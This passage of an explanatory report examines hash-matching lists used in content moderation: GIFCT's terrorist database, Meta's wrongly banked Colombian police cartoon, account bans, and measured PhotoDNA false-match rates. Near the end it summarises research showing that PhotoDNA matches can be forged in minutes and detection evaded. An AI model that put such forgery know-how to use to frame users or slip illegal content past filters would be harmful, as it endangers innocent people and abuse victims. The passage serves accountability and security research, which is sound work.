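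The high level of agreement is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't measure the error rate. Members choose what to comment on, and they are most likely to see widely shared items. A company that opens a match, decides the post is a news report and leaves it up doesn't have to tell anyone. NCMEC reviews a file repeatedly before listing it, whereas any second opinion from another company in GIFCT's database comes after the entry is in use, and usually nobody records one.

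Entries also become harder to check as they age. A company that removes a terrorist video keeps its copy only as long as its retention policy and privacy law allow. Once it deletes the copy, the hash remains, but nobody can recheck the entry against the original because GIFCT has no copy either. If a matching video turns up later, a reviewer can examine it but cannot confirm that it is the file the first company saw, or that the company judged that file correctly.

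GIFCT lists no longer holding the original content among the ordinary reasons for a member to remove a hash. Members don't have to remove such hashes, though, and GIFCT does not publish how many remain on the list. Removing one may delete a correct entry, but if it stays and is wrong, nobody may be able to find the mistake. An audit like Concentrix's check of NCMEC's list could cover only the items that some member still holds.

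X, which co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, left in 2025. If its hashes stayed in the database, the company best placed to answer questions about them is no longer a member.

GIFCT gives three other reasons for removal. A member may find a mistake when it reviews its own hashes, or may reconsider a hash after another member disagrees. The context may also have changed, because extremists sometimes adopt existing material or use it in a new way. This last reason rarely applies to abuse images, which remain abuse images when the context changes. But a picture on a terrorist list can become a wrong entry, or a harmless picture can come to belong there, without any change to the file. Members do remove hashes for some of these reasons, and during 2024 they removed enough to reduce the total slightly.

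### The START review

In 2024 GIFCT set up a working group to examine the database. According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups*, the group was meant to make the database more transparent and accurate by reviewing the inclusion criteria, finding gaps and suggesting expansions. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research programme at the University of Maryland, led the group. Representatives of member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations took part. START's researchers then led the writing of GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, which covers the state of the database, how members use it and how well it works.

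According to GIFCT (2025), the group made recommendations on transparency and accuracy, including changes to the inclusion criteria, and GIFCT promised to implement recommendations throughout 2025. The group also discussed what discourages members from giving feedback, which GIFCT promised to address.

GIFCT's next annual report reflects little of this. For 2025, it describes the same types of label and the same reasons for removal from the database, and gives the same 2% figure for feedback. It does not state which of START's recommendations GIFCT has adopted, though GIFCT may have made changes that only members can see. For 2026, GIFCT planned a "Signals Community of Practice", a group in which members would discuss how to refine the database and share other kinds of information. The planned topics were audio analysis, link sharing, and mapping how users move between services. All three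 could help members find more material, but none deals directly with rechecking what is already listed.

### Objections from outside

Civil society groups have long objected that the database concentrates on Islamist content. GIFCT hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess the database's effect on human rights, and BSR reported in 2021. According to GIFCT's summary of the main findings, many of the people BSR consulted thought the narrow scope reflected wider discrimination in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist extremism and too little to white supremacism. BSR saw the review of the inclusion rules as a chance to correct this. GIFCT presents its later expansions partly as a response to an Islamist-extremist bias in "the larger counterterrorism field".

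The expansions changed what members may add but left existing entries in place. In July 2021, labels tied to the UN list covered about 93% of the hashed content. The database has gained only about 88,000 distinct items since then, so material from UN-listed groups must still be the majority unless members have removed much of the older content. GIFCT breaks down its labels by behaviour and by attack but not by ideology, so outsiders can't measure how far the balance has shifted.

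A list that consists mainly of Islamist material will probably also produce most of its wrong removals among people who discuss, report on or protest against Islamist groups, although the imbalance does not itself make any entry wrong. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which summarises a discussion held by this alliance of companies and human rights groups, identifies Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages as more likely to suffer wrongful enforcement, but gives no figures.

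Global Network Initiative raises a separate objection, that removed content may be impossible to recover even when it has documentary or evidentiary value. This concern applies especially to GIFCT's graphic violence label, which about 350,000 hashes now have. In 2021 the label covered murder, execution, rape, torture and serious injury of defenceless people, including prisoners, and war crimes investigators may need footage of such acts. GIFCT's general answer is that adding a hash does not itself remove content, because each member decides what to do with its own copy. A member could hide a video from the public and keep it for investigators, but GIFCT's account of the database describes no arrangement for doing so. The retention limits that stop members from rechecking an entry also lead to the deletion of the copy that a court might want.

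Critics also worry that all the other members will adopt one company's judgement. Meta made a similar mistake internally, with a cartoon in one of its banks. GIFCT replies that its rules cover only severe material on which members broadly agree, and that a match triggers no automatic action on another member's service. That safeguard helps a company with enough trained reviewers, but the Global Network Initiative points out that smaller platforms have less capacity to review what the shared data flags. A small team that sees a terrorism label from a much larger company also has little reason to trust its own view over that label.

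GIFCT requires its members to let users appeal when a post is removed, but its published reasons for removing a hash from its database do not include a successful appeal. A platform that reverses its decision can record its disagreement in the database, and a member then decides whether to remove the hash. If the hash stays, another platform may remove the same post.

GIFCT presents its members' independence as a safeguard because they can reject wrong entries, but they can also ignore correct ones. This independence has drawn criticism from the Counter Extremism Project, whose *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* complained that the public could learn little about what members do with the hashes.

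The Global Network Initiative does not want companies to abandon these databases. One participant in its discussion thought that the human rights risks of not using them were probably larger, especially for protecting children and preventing violence. The Initiative credits GIFCT with assessing its effects on human rights, consulting civil society and reporting regularly. It recommends human review of high-risk matches, ways for users to contest decisions, and public reporting on how operators handle errors. GIFCT has since committed, in *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026), to assessing and reducing the human rights risks of its main tools, including the database. It has also opened its Operating Board to companies other than its founders, as BSR recommended, and Discord and Twitch joined for 2026. These changes give more people a say in running the database, but they don't yet give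 members more reason to leave feedback or give anyone a way to examine an entry whose original is gone.

### A smaller list that keeps its files

Tech Against Terrorism builds its hash list from an archive of the content itself. The archive holds 53,990 files, about an eighth of the number of distinct items in GIFCT's collection. Tech Against Terrorism reports that it has used these files to hash 213,512 pieces of content.

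Because Tech Against Terrorism keeps the files, it avoids the problem that retention limits create for GIFCT's members. If a platform disputes an entry, it can re-examine the file and correct the record. It can also compute new hashes when a better function becomes available, which nobody can do from an old hash. One organisation applies one set of criteria, so users of the list don't have to guess which company's rules an entry reflects. The drawback is that they depend on one organisation's reading of the context, without the check that disagreement between companies provides.

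Tech Against Terrorism classifies material using both human review and machine learning. A classifier is likely to struggle to tell propaganda from reporting, which is the distinction that makes this work difficult. The archive makes it possible to check entries, but Tech Against Terrorism doesn't publish an error rate or the share of entries that a person has checked.

Tech Against Terrorism says that terrorist lists are small partly because work on them is still at an early stage, while work against CSAM has had decades of settled law, enforcement and funding. It wants to work with the operators of other lists, and objects to organisations that withhold information for commercial gain. Cooperation would make the lists more accurate as well as larger. If Tech Against Terrorism's archive holds a video that is also listed in GIFCT's database, someone could recheck the GIFCT entry even after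 the company that added it had deleted its copy.

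## What happens when a harmless image is put on a list?

When a harmless image is on a list, the platform keeps removing copies of it until somebody deletes the entry. People who appeal may get their own posts back, but a successful appeal does not stop the platform from removing other copies. The best evidence comes from Meta, which put a political cartoon about the Colombian police into its image bank for criminal organisations. Meta's Oversight Board took up the case in 2022, asked the company 26 questions and published much of what it learned.

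### A cartoon in the wrong bank

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. It imitated the crest of the national police but showed three officers with raised batons kicking and beating a person on the ground. The text named the force and added "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

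Meta removed the comment in January 2022, 16 months later. It had three views, and nobody had reported it. The picture matched an image that a reviewer had mistakenly added to the criminal organisations bank. The Board did not publish the date of that mistake. A search of existing posts would explain how the software found the comment.

The user appealed and lost. Meta no longer cited its policy on dangerous organisations, but ruled that the cartoon broke its policy on violence and incitement. After the Board selected the case, Meta admitted that both decisions were wrong and restored the comment, about a month after removing it.

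Two reviewers had to agree before an image entered a bank under the dangerous organisations policy, which should have kept the cartoon out. Neither Meta nor the Board explained publicly how it got through. Of the 215 people who appealed against its removal, 210 won, so reviewers on appeal were wrong about 2.3% of the time. At that rate, two independent reviewers would both be wrong about once in 1,850 attempts. The estimate is crude, since an appeal reviewer knows that somebody has objected. Still, either the first two reviewers did not judge independently, or Meta banks so many images that such rare double errors happen anyway.

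### What one entry can cost

After lengthy data checks, Meta worked out how many posts it had removed because of the cartoon. It then barred the Oversight Board from publishing the number because it said the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board called the removals extremely disproportionate "even considering Meta's scale of operation".

The 215 appeals are a minimum count of the posts Meta removed, because they exclude users who did not appeal. If one user in ten appealed, Meta removed about 2,150 posts, and if one in a hundred did, it removed 21,500. The public record doesn't show which figure is closer.

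A wrong entry causes roughly S + rT removals, where S is the number of copies already on the platform (counted only if the bank searches old posts), r is the number of new copies users post each day, and T is the number of days until somebody deletes the entry. For example, a hypothetical picture with 500 existing copies and 40 new ones a day would be removed 580 times if the entry were deleted after two days, and 1,700 times if it were deleted after 30. Once the mistake has happened, the company controls only T. The same mistake does the most harm when people most want to share the picture, such as a popular political image during a protest, because r is then high.

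Meta's removals of the posts also led to strikes, which are marks against an account, and to limits on what some users could do. Meta reversed the remaining removals and these penalties only after the Board selected the case.

Meta had another large matching error around the time of the cartoon. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US digital rights group, noted in a comment to the Board that Meta had restored more than 413,000 items in one quarter after a bug in its matching technology. The group then described these as 400,000 mistaken entries. The figure does not support that description because it counts restored items, and a bug could remove that many through a few wrong entries or through false matches with correct ones.

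### Why 210 successful appeals left the entry in place

When a user appeals, a reviewer considers only that one post. If the reviewer finds it harmless, Meta restores it, but the image's hash stays in the bank, so the next copy matches again. Each of the 210 successful appeals was evidence that the image didn't belong in the bank, but none led anyone to delete its hash.

Meta did have a system for using that evidence, with two alerts running on this bank. One flagged images that were spreading widely, and the other flagged images whose removal users often appealed successfully. The Oversight Board learned that the cartoon's removals and successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at around the time the user lost the comment. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for checking it, and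 Meta did not say when it would have dealt with the alert.

The software had therefore detected the problem, but the handoff to a person who could fix it failed, so more sensitive detection would not have helped.

The Board learned of the entry from one of the few users whose appeal had failed. A user who wins gets the post back and has nothing to take to the Board. If Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the entry could have stayed in the bank without any outsider knowing, unless Meta had referred the case itself.

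A match may also influence the people who hear appeals. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that moderators who know that a post matches a bank may be more likely to remove it. Meta told the Board that its banks can supply guidance to reviewers. The high success rate of appeals over the cartoon suggests that any such influence was weak there, but a drawing of policemen is an easy case. Reviewers may find it harder to overrule a bank when an image is ambiguous.

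### Rechecks and circuit breakers

The Board made three recommendations, which Meta had to answer but did not have to accept. The first was to recheck any entry that attracts many appeals, many of them successful. To meet it, Meta had to tell the Board what rates would trigger a recheck and confirm publicly that rechecks covered every bank of prohibited content.

Meta accepted this in part in November 2022. Its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, explained that some teams running banks already did it and that others would follow at different speeds. The most useful measure it described was an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, if these are a reasonable proportion of the total. A reviewer then decides whether the image belongs in the bank, and staff can move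 a harmless image to an "ignore" bank.

If staff do nothing, removals continue after an alert but stay stopped after a circuit breaker trips. The cartoon had 42 successful appeals for every failed one, so it would almost certainly have tripped a circuit breaker early. The drawback is that harmful copies stay up if reviewers have wrongly upheld a few appeals, which matters more for a bank of abuse images than for one of gang symbols. Meta did not name the banks that use the feature.

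Meta (2023) reported further changes that May. In some policy areas, staff reviewed successful appeals by hand to find wrongly banked images, and Meta hoped to automate this within the year. Some areas now required at least three reviewers to agree before an image was banked. On the crude estimate above, a third independent reviewer would cut the chance of a unanimous mistake to about one in 80,000, though the gain would be much smaller if all three misunderstood the rule in the same way. Meta also ran periodic clean-ups to remove misclassified images.

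That November, Meta (2023) declared the first recommendation complete. It had set up a working group to advise teams on running banks and to develop common standards for rechecks "where applicable". It did not publicly state the rates that would trigger a recheck or confirm that every bank was covered, so it had not shown that it met the Board's second test.

The clearest public assurance came later, in Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), which describes a system that detects when a banked image increasingly matches harmless posts, so that staff can review it again. Meta confirmed that the system covers all its banks for dangerous organisations, the policy under which it had banked the cartoon. It gave no such assurance there about banks for other policies, such as hate speech or child exploitation.

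### Deadlines for deleting an entry

The Board's second recommendation was that Meta limit the time between flagging an entry for a recheck and deleting it if it proves harmless. The Board also wanted a year of data on whether Meta was meeting its target.

Meta replied that many banks already had strict standards, but that one limit could not suit them all because some teams fill their banks in response to events and others do so ahead of elections. It mentioned 48 hours for some established banks. It is unclear whether staff must identify heavily appealed entries within 48 hours or look for entries that attract many appeals in that time. Under either reading, Meta gave no deadline for deleting a wrong entry.

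By May 2023, Meta had alerts in some policy areas that called in a reviewer when removals of a newly banked image passed a set rate. In November, it was still aiming for an upper limit across its banks "where feasible", and it postponed its next report until the third quarter of 2024. Meta's status table, *Oversight Board recommendations*, still listed the recommendation as "in progress" when it was last updated in June 2026, more than three and a half years after the company first responded to it.

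In a June 2025 decision, the Oversight Board credited Meta with responding to this recommendation by creating a system to flag spikes in wrongful removals. The Board had asked for more than a flag, because an alert had already gone off for the cartoon and nobody had acted on it. Meta has not published a deadline that would show whether staff now respond faster.

### The error rates Meta won't publish

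The Board's third recommendation was that Meta publish how often harmless content gets into the banks, broken down by policy. Meta usually audited one bank at a time, and the Board was particularly worried that the company did not measure accuracy for each policy. At the time, Meta was developing a single measure for all its banks.

Meta refused to publish the rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people because matching is one part of a larger system and a later step may correct a matching error. The argument has some merit, because an error rate among entries does not show how often people post the wrongly listed pictures. But the Board had also asked for the number of posts affected and for examples of errors, which would have supplied much of the missing context. The cartoon case also weakens Meta's argument, because appeals corrected individual posts but not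 the listing that caused the errors.

In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta described plans to give the Board a confidential overview of how accurately it enforces its policies. This might let the Board check some of Meta's claims, but the public would not see the figures. Meta also did not mention banks when describing the overview. NCMEC let an outside company examine every file on its list and published the number of disputed entries. Meta has released nothing comparable for its banks, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether the cartoon was a rare accident or a typical one.

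### When the entry is correct and the removal is still wrong

In March 2024, gunmen killed at least 143 people at a concert hall near Moscow. Meta banned footage showing the moment of the attack on visible victims, and added what appeared to be a bystander's video to its reference database. Two users then posted clips of it, one offering prayers for those affected and the other condemning terrorism. According to the Oversight Board's *Footage of Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024), Meta's software removed both within minutes, before either had reached 50 views.

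The video broke Meta's rule whatever its caption, so the entry was correct. The Board agreed that the posts violated the rule but overturned the removals, because a majority considered the footage important news that Meta should have allowed with a warning screen. A minority would have kept the posts down to protect the dignity of the victims and their families.

Rechecks triggered by successful appeals can't catch this kind of problem. Both users appealed, but human reviewers upheld the removals because they applied the same rule that had put the video in the bank.

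Meta had at least set this bank to remove posts without penalising the people who shared them, since many would have had good reasons. A third user posted a still image that might have come from the same video. The matching system missed it, for reasons the Board could not establish, and it stayed up until the next day and was viewed about 6,000 times. A human reviewer then removed it and gave the user a strike, which led to a 30-day ban on creating content. Meta withdrew the strike after the Board took the case. Users who shared similar footage with similar intentions were penalised differently depending on whether software or a person had found the post.

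Symbols raise the same difficulty. In its 2025 decision, the Oversight Board considered three posts containing the kolovrat, a type of swastika used by neo-Nazis and by some pagans with no apparent extremist purpose, and the Odal rune, which comes from an old alphabet. The Board upheld Meta's decisions on all three, but worried that Meta's data were too coarse to show how often its rules on such symbols led to wrongful removals. It asked for alerts like those for banks, and Meta replied that its existing system already covered banked symbols.

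A case about explicit AI-generated images raised the opposite concern, about how images get into a bank. Neowin's *Meta should improve safety mechanisms for the victims of explicit AI deepfakes* reported that Meta said it relies on media reports when adding images. That would tend to favour victims whose cases reach the press.

### Do wrong entries explain the account bans?

Many Instagram and Facebook users have complained that Meta permanently banned them for posting child sexual exploitation content when they had posted none. Nothing public shows whether wrong entries, false matches, classifiers or something else caused these bans.

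The main public record of the complaints is the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026. The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers whose owner had posted threats of violence against a journalist, and the Board upheld the ban. But its call for public comments drew more than 750 eligible submissions, largely from people who disputed or did not understand their own bans, and many of these concerned child exploitation. Some commenters reported that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Others blamed strangers who had taken over their accounts.

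These accounts come from people who chose to write in, and the Board did not investigate them individually. It called them anecdotal but considered the volume and consistency of the complaints a serious concern. The Board did not mention banks or hash matching in its decision.

A wrong entry in one of Meta's child exploitation banks could cause someone to lose their account and be reported to the police. Meta can disable an account over a single post of such material, whereas most violations bring a strike at worst, and the cartoon case shows that a wrong entry can lead to account penalties. But the same could happen if a classifier misjudged a new family photograph or a hacker posted real abuse images from a stolen account.

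Meta could use its records to distinguish these explanations. If a wrong entry were responsible, many of the banned users would have posted copies of one picture. Classifier errors would involve many different pictures, and hacked accounts would contain genuine abuse material. The users can't make this comparison, and many reported that they received no explanation or could not download their content.

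The Oversight Board criticised appeals that run the same decision through the same automated process again. That criticism would apply especially to hash matches, because comparing the same file with the same entry always gives the same result. Users also cannot challenge an account ban through the route that exposed the cartoon, because the Board's rules do not let it hear individual appeals against bans. It took this case because Meta referred it.

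Because the decision was a pilot, it contained principles for the industry and no formal recommendations to Meta. The Board wants platforms to tell users what part automation played in a penalty, and to publish the number of accounts they disable after a single violation, broken down by rule. Those totals would show how many people Meta bans for child exploitation, but not how many of the bans began with a match to a list. In 2022, the Center for Democracy & Technology had proposed a more direct remedy, telling users when a post matches a bank and letting them appeal against the entry itself.

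## How can a harmless image match a listed one?

A harmless image can match a listed one by accident or because somebody forged the match, even when the list is correct. An accidental match is very unlikely for any one pair of images, but a large platform makes so many comparisons that it may still get some. Forging a match for PhotoDNA used to take hours of computing, but in 2026 researchers in Belgium did it in seconds or minutes. Nobody appears to have documented a forged match outside a laboratory.

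### Where "one in 50 billion" comes from

The error rate people usually quote for PhotoDNA, one in 50 billion, began as a target. In 2008, Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid, the computer scientist who later developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, listed four requirements for any matching technology, according to *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 paper by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel from KU Leuven in Belgium. The technology would have to check an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly classify an image as child pornography no more than once in 50 billion, classify at least 99% of such images correctly, and share no identifiable content.

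Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, presented the target as a result, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that PhotoDNA's technique had an expected error rate of about one in 50 billion. He was arguing against waiting for AI to do the job, and contrasted the figure with a Facebook system that could tell broccoli from marijuana only 91% of the time. He did not describe a test, give a match threshold, or say whether the rate applied to each image or to each comparison between an image and a database entry.

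The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) then repeated the number as an upper limit "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote this passage and trace the estimate to Farid's testimony, which reports no testing. The Commission's 2025 report of the same title kept the number, giving a false positive rate "as low as 1 in 50 billion for some tools", and its notes link to the same testimony.

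Farid has also seemed to doubt that anyone could meet the target. In a 2021 interview on SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast*, the host read out the early requirements, including the one in 50 billion, and Farid replied that any one of them would have been impossible with the technology of the time "and even today". He may have meant the harder task of recognising abuse images that nobody had listed, because he added that the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem. If so, the remark neither contradicts his testimony nor supports the figure.

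Other organisations have given different rates. A case study by ICMEC, an international organisation for missing and exploited children, gives one in 10 billion. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* cites an NCMEC claim of less than one in a trillion, and suggests that this figure may combine measurement with mathematical assumptions. The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of 100, and none comes with a published test.

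The closest thing to a test is Farid's 2011 remark that PhotoDNA had scanned over two billion images without a false positive. Microsoft had found about 2,500 matches by then, few enough for staff to check each one. By a standard rule, if something has not happened in n trials, its highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n. For two billion images that limit is one in 670 million, which is very good but much higher than one in 50 billion. Supporting one in 50 billion as a rate per image would take about 150 billion scans without an error. If the rate is per comparison, the same test would be enough with a list of only 75 entries, because two billion images times 75 entries makes 150 billion comparisons.

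### Per image or per comparison?

Suppose a platform checks N uploads against a list of M entries. If p is the chance that a harmless image falsely matches anything on the list, the platform should expect N × p false matches. If p is the chance that one harmless image falsely matches one entry, it should expect N × M × p. For a billion uploads and a million entries, the two readings give very different results:

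| One in 50 billion is the rate per | Calculation | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 billion ÷ 50 billion | 0.02 |
| Comparison | 1 billion × 1 million ÷ 50 billion | 20,000 |

If one in 50 billion is the rate per image, the platform could run for years without a false match. If it is the rate per comparison, one upload in 50,000 is a false match, and doubling the length of the list would double that rate. A rate per image therefore means little without the size of the list, which nobody who quotes one in 50 billion gives.

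Whether 20,000 false matches is a lot depends on how many real ones there are. Microsoft told the European Commission that it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as CSAM, about one in 370,000. With a million entries in the database and an error rate of one in 50 billion per comparison, it would also have had about 192,000 false matches, more than seven for every real one. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate, but it reported reversing its initial decisions on only 34 items, and it would surely have noticed 192,000 mistakes.

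Google's figures help narrow the range. Its reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items its hash matching flagged in 2023 (1.14%) and 10 of 1,834 in 2024 (0.55%). Some of those may have been correct matches to wrong entries, which Google did not count separately. If Microsoft's matches were wrong as often as Google's in 2024, about 140 of them would have been mistakes, or one for every 68 million items. That rate is more than 700 times higher than one in 50 billion per image. It is also more than 1,300 times lower than the rate expected if one in 50 billion applied to each comparison and the list had a million entries.

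This estimate applies one company's errors to another company's traffic, and the two use different tools, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It still suggests that false matches are a small nuisance for a company that reviews its matches, and that the famous figure doesn't describe how often they occur.

Meta reported an even lower error ratio, 0.32% in 2023 and 0.12% in 2024, but it calculates the ratio differently. It divides the number of items it restored by the number it acted on, so a mistake counts only if Meta later reversed it. The Commission found that companies had not separated errors by technology and that their ratios were not necessarily comparable.

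### Tests on ordinary photographs

Microsoft has not published the threshold or distance measure that PhotoDNA uses to match images, so independent researchers have to guess them. They usually treat each hash as a list of 144 numbers between 0 and 255 and calculate the straight-line distance between two lists. For example, two hashes that differ by 12.5 in every number are 150 apart. A higher threshold allows less similar hashes to match, as with the digit counts described earlier.

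*Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* reports a test that compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, a demanding set because the pictures look so alike. No two different photographs matched at a threshold of 200 or below. At 225, 0.3% of the pictures had a false match, and at 500 nearly a fifth did.

The other test used 160,000 everyday photographs. The researcher picked 600 at random and compared each with all the others. The closest pair, 50 apart, were colour and black-and-white versions of one photograph, which ought to match. The next pair, 221 apart, appeared to come from a series taken within a short time. The next closest were photographs of giraffes that had moved their heads between shots.

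At a threshold between 150 and 175, the researcher saw no false matches, and PhotoDNA recognised about 99% of copies that had undergone routine compression or resizing. The study recommends that range as a compromise, but warns that services that check billions of images against longer lists may need a stricter setting.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared every pair in a set of 202,599 unaltered celebrity portraits. This made about 20.5 billion comparisons, some 200 times as many as in the two earlier tests together. They treated at least 4,629 of the pictures as duplicates or near-duplicates that should match.

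| Threshold | False matches | False matches per comparison | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 1 in 20.5 billion | 24.1% |
| 175 | 32 | 1 in 641 million | 17.8% |

These results don't conflict with the more reassuring ones. At the rate Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found for a threshold of 175, the earlier tests would be expected to produce about 0.15 false matches in total, so finding none was the likely outcome.

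Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses the 2008 target of one in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. Their conclusion depends on reading the target as a rate per image, which is supported by its wording, since it refers to misclassifying "an image". At the stricter threshold, two of the 202,599 portraits, or 0.001%, were involved in a false match. But each portrait was compared with more than 200,000 others, and the rate per comparison was only about 2.4 times worse than the target. That rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single false match, and the data are consistent with anything from about one in 3.7 billion to one in 810 billion. At the looser threshold, PhotoDNA misses the target on either reading, because even the rate per comparison was one in 641 million, 78 times worse than the target.

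To estimate how common false matches would be in larger collections, they calculated how long an ideal hash, made of independent random binary digits, would have to be to produce as many false matches as they saw. PhotoDNA's hash is 1,152 binary digits long, but on portraits it produced as many false matches as an ideal hash of about 34 digits at the threshold of 150 and about 29 at the looser threshold of 175. They estimate that among 100 million portraits, 0.51% would falsely match at least one other at 150 and 16.1% at 175.

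Those last figures are for 100 million pictures compared with one another, whereas a platform compares uploads with a list. For a list of a million entries, the same model predicts a false match for roughly one upload in 20,000 at the stricter threshold. At that rate, Microsoft's 9.6 billion items would have produced about 480,000 false matches, far more than seems likely from its reports. Its system must have a lower rate in practice, perhaps because most uploads aren't close-up faces, or because Microsoft uses a stricter setting or a shorter list.

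Faces seem to be the main difficulty. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel repeated the test with the same number of pictures without people, they found no false matches in 20.5 billion comparisons, which still allows for a rate as high as one in 6.8 billion. Frontal portraits share a layout, so a hash that describes layout has less to distinguish them by.

The effect was easier to see in Apple's NeuralHash, whose hash has 96 binary digits. For pictures without people, each digit was 1 about half the time. For faces, 30 of the 96 digits were strongly biased towards one value, and many tended to change together, so the hash carried less information than its length implies. If every digit were random and independent, finding two different pictures with the same hash would take about 280 trillion pictures on average. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found a pair after about 70,000 portraits, and 12 such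 collisions in the whole set. Apple told them that it had reproduced all their results and was investigating solutions.

The portraits are a poor sample of what people upload. They are mostly frontal pictures of celebrities, and more than 70% show white people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that error rates on real abuse images may be lower. Only organisations with access to such images can lawfully test this. The researchers asked such organisations for help, but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper.

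### Why an average can't give the rate

The usual distance between unrelated images isn't enough to work out the rate of false matches. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, measured those distances for six hashing functions. They compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random, about 50 million comparisons per function.

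Meta's PDQ performed best. Two unrelated pictures differed on average in exactly half of its 256 digits. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was about 8 digits, almost what coin tosses would give. If the distances followed a bell curve, unrelated pictures would practically never fall within the recommended threshold of 31 digits, which is nearly 12 standard deviations below the average. Yet the closest pair in the test differed in only 10 digits.

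McKeown and Buchanan do not identify that pair. It may have been two versions of one photograph, because they had removed only exact duplicates from the collection. Either way, a bell curve fitted to typical pairs does not predict the unusual pairs that cause matches, so an estimate based on it will be far too low. Figures such as one in a trillion may arise this way. A reliable rate has to come from counting the matches in a very large test and looking at each one.

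### What a looser threshold buys

In the portrait test, loosening the threshold from 150 to 175 correctly matched 294 more pictures but also produced 31 more false matches. The collection had unusually many duplicates, so the ratio of correct to false matches would probably be worse in ordinary traffic.

If one in 370,000 uploads is a copy of a listed image, as Microsoft's figures suggest, a billion uploads would include about 2,700 copies. Recognising another 6.3% of them, the gain in the portrait test, would catch about 170 more. With a million entries in the database, there would also be about 1.5 million more false matches if every upload resembled a celebrity portrait. Even if the true number were a thousandth of that, the platform would have about nine more false matches for each extra copy it caught.

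A company with enough reviewers might accept that trade-off for abuse images, since missing one can prolong harm to a child. The European Commission says companies are free to make this choice for their own services and use human review to filter out the extra false matches. A company that removes posts or suspends accounts before anyone reviews the match has much less reason to loosen its settings.

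The two studies of PhotoDNA also use different definitions of an error. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treated separate photographs of one person in almost the same pose as ones that should match. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* treats matches within a series of photographs as collisions. Two frames taken a second apart could therefore count as a missed match in one study and a false match in the other. The 24.1% figure probably overstates how often PhotoDNA misses a true copy of a listed file.

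For abuse images, a match with a neighbouring frame from the same series is often useful, because that frame may show the same crime. But a series can also contain frames that show nothing illegal, so a system that matches neighbouring frames may flag a harmless picture.

### Pictures with little in them

Near-blank pictures, such as a dark room or a page with one line of text, contain little for a perceptual hash to record, so two of them can match even if they show different things. McKeown and Buchanan excluded one function from their study early on because their version gave the same hash to many pictures with black backgrounds or similar colours. Another function, Blockhash, averages the shade of each block of a picture, and earlier research had found it weak on plain backgrounds. It produced two groups of more than 50 photographs, with each group sharing one hash. A third function gave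 5,527 photographs the same hash. With PDQ and NeuralHash, no more than five photographs shared a hash.

One near-blank entry on a known-bad list can cause as many false matches as many ordinary entries, because every near-blank upload may match it. Operators can use PDQ's quality score to keep near-blank images out of perceptual matching, both as list entries and as uploads. A cryptographic hash can still find exact copies of them.

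Shared elements have a weaker effect. McKeown and Buchanan found that most functions placed unrelated pictures closer together when they all carried the same logo or frame, though the change was small for PDQ. This could matter for lists of terrorist content, since a group's releases often carry the same branding.

### Forged matches

Researchers forged matches for NeuralHash soon after its release in 2021. Forging matches for PhotoDNA had been harder. Earlier attempts took hours on parallel machines and produced hashes close but not identical to the target, and *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* notes that the resulting pictures contained noise.

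*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026), a preprint from Ghent University and KU Leuven, reports forging matches, including exact ones, for a large and varied set of images. The success rate was at or close to 100%, and each forgery took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. The researchers conclude that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illegal content, because it is easy to incriminate someone by sending them a harmless picture that matches a listed one. They also found that people can avoid detection.

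Their third finding was that they could recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash, although PhotoDNA's designer had described the function as irreversible. Researchers had rebuilt pictures from hashes before, but it was unclear how much of the result came from the hash and how much from the AI system that filled in the rest. If the new finding holds, a leaked list would help forgers and also reveal something about the victims' images.

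The researchers contacted the companies before publishing either 2026 paper. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and focused on fixing the problems, and confirm that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks in the Ghent and Leuven preprint affect the deployed version, and that the details were being withheld for safety. Microsoft has not said publicly whether forged matches are among those attacks, and does not appear to have publicly disputed either paper.

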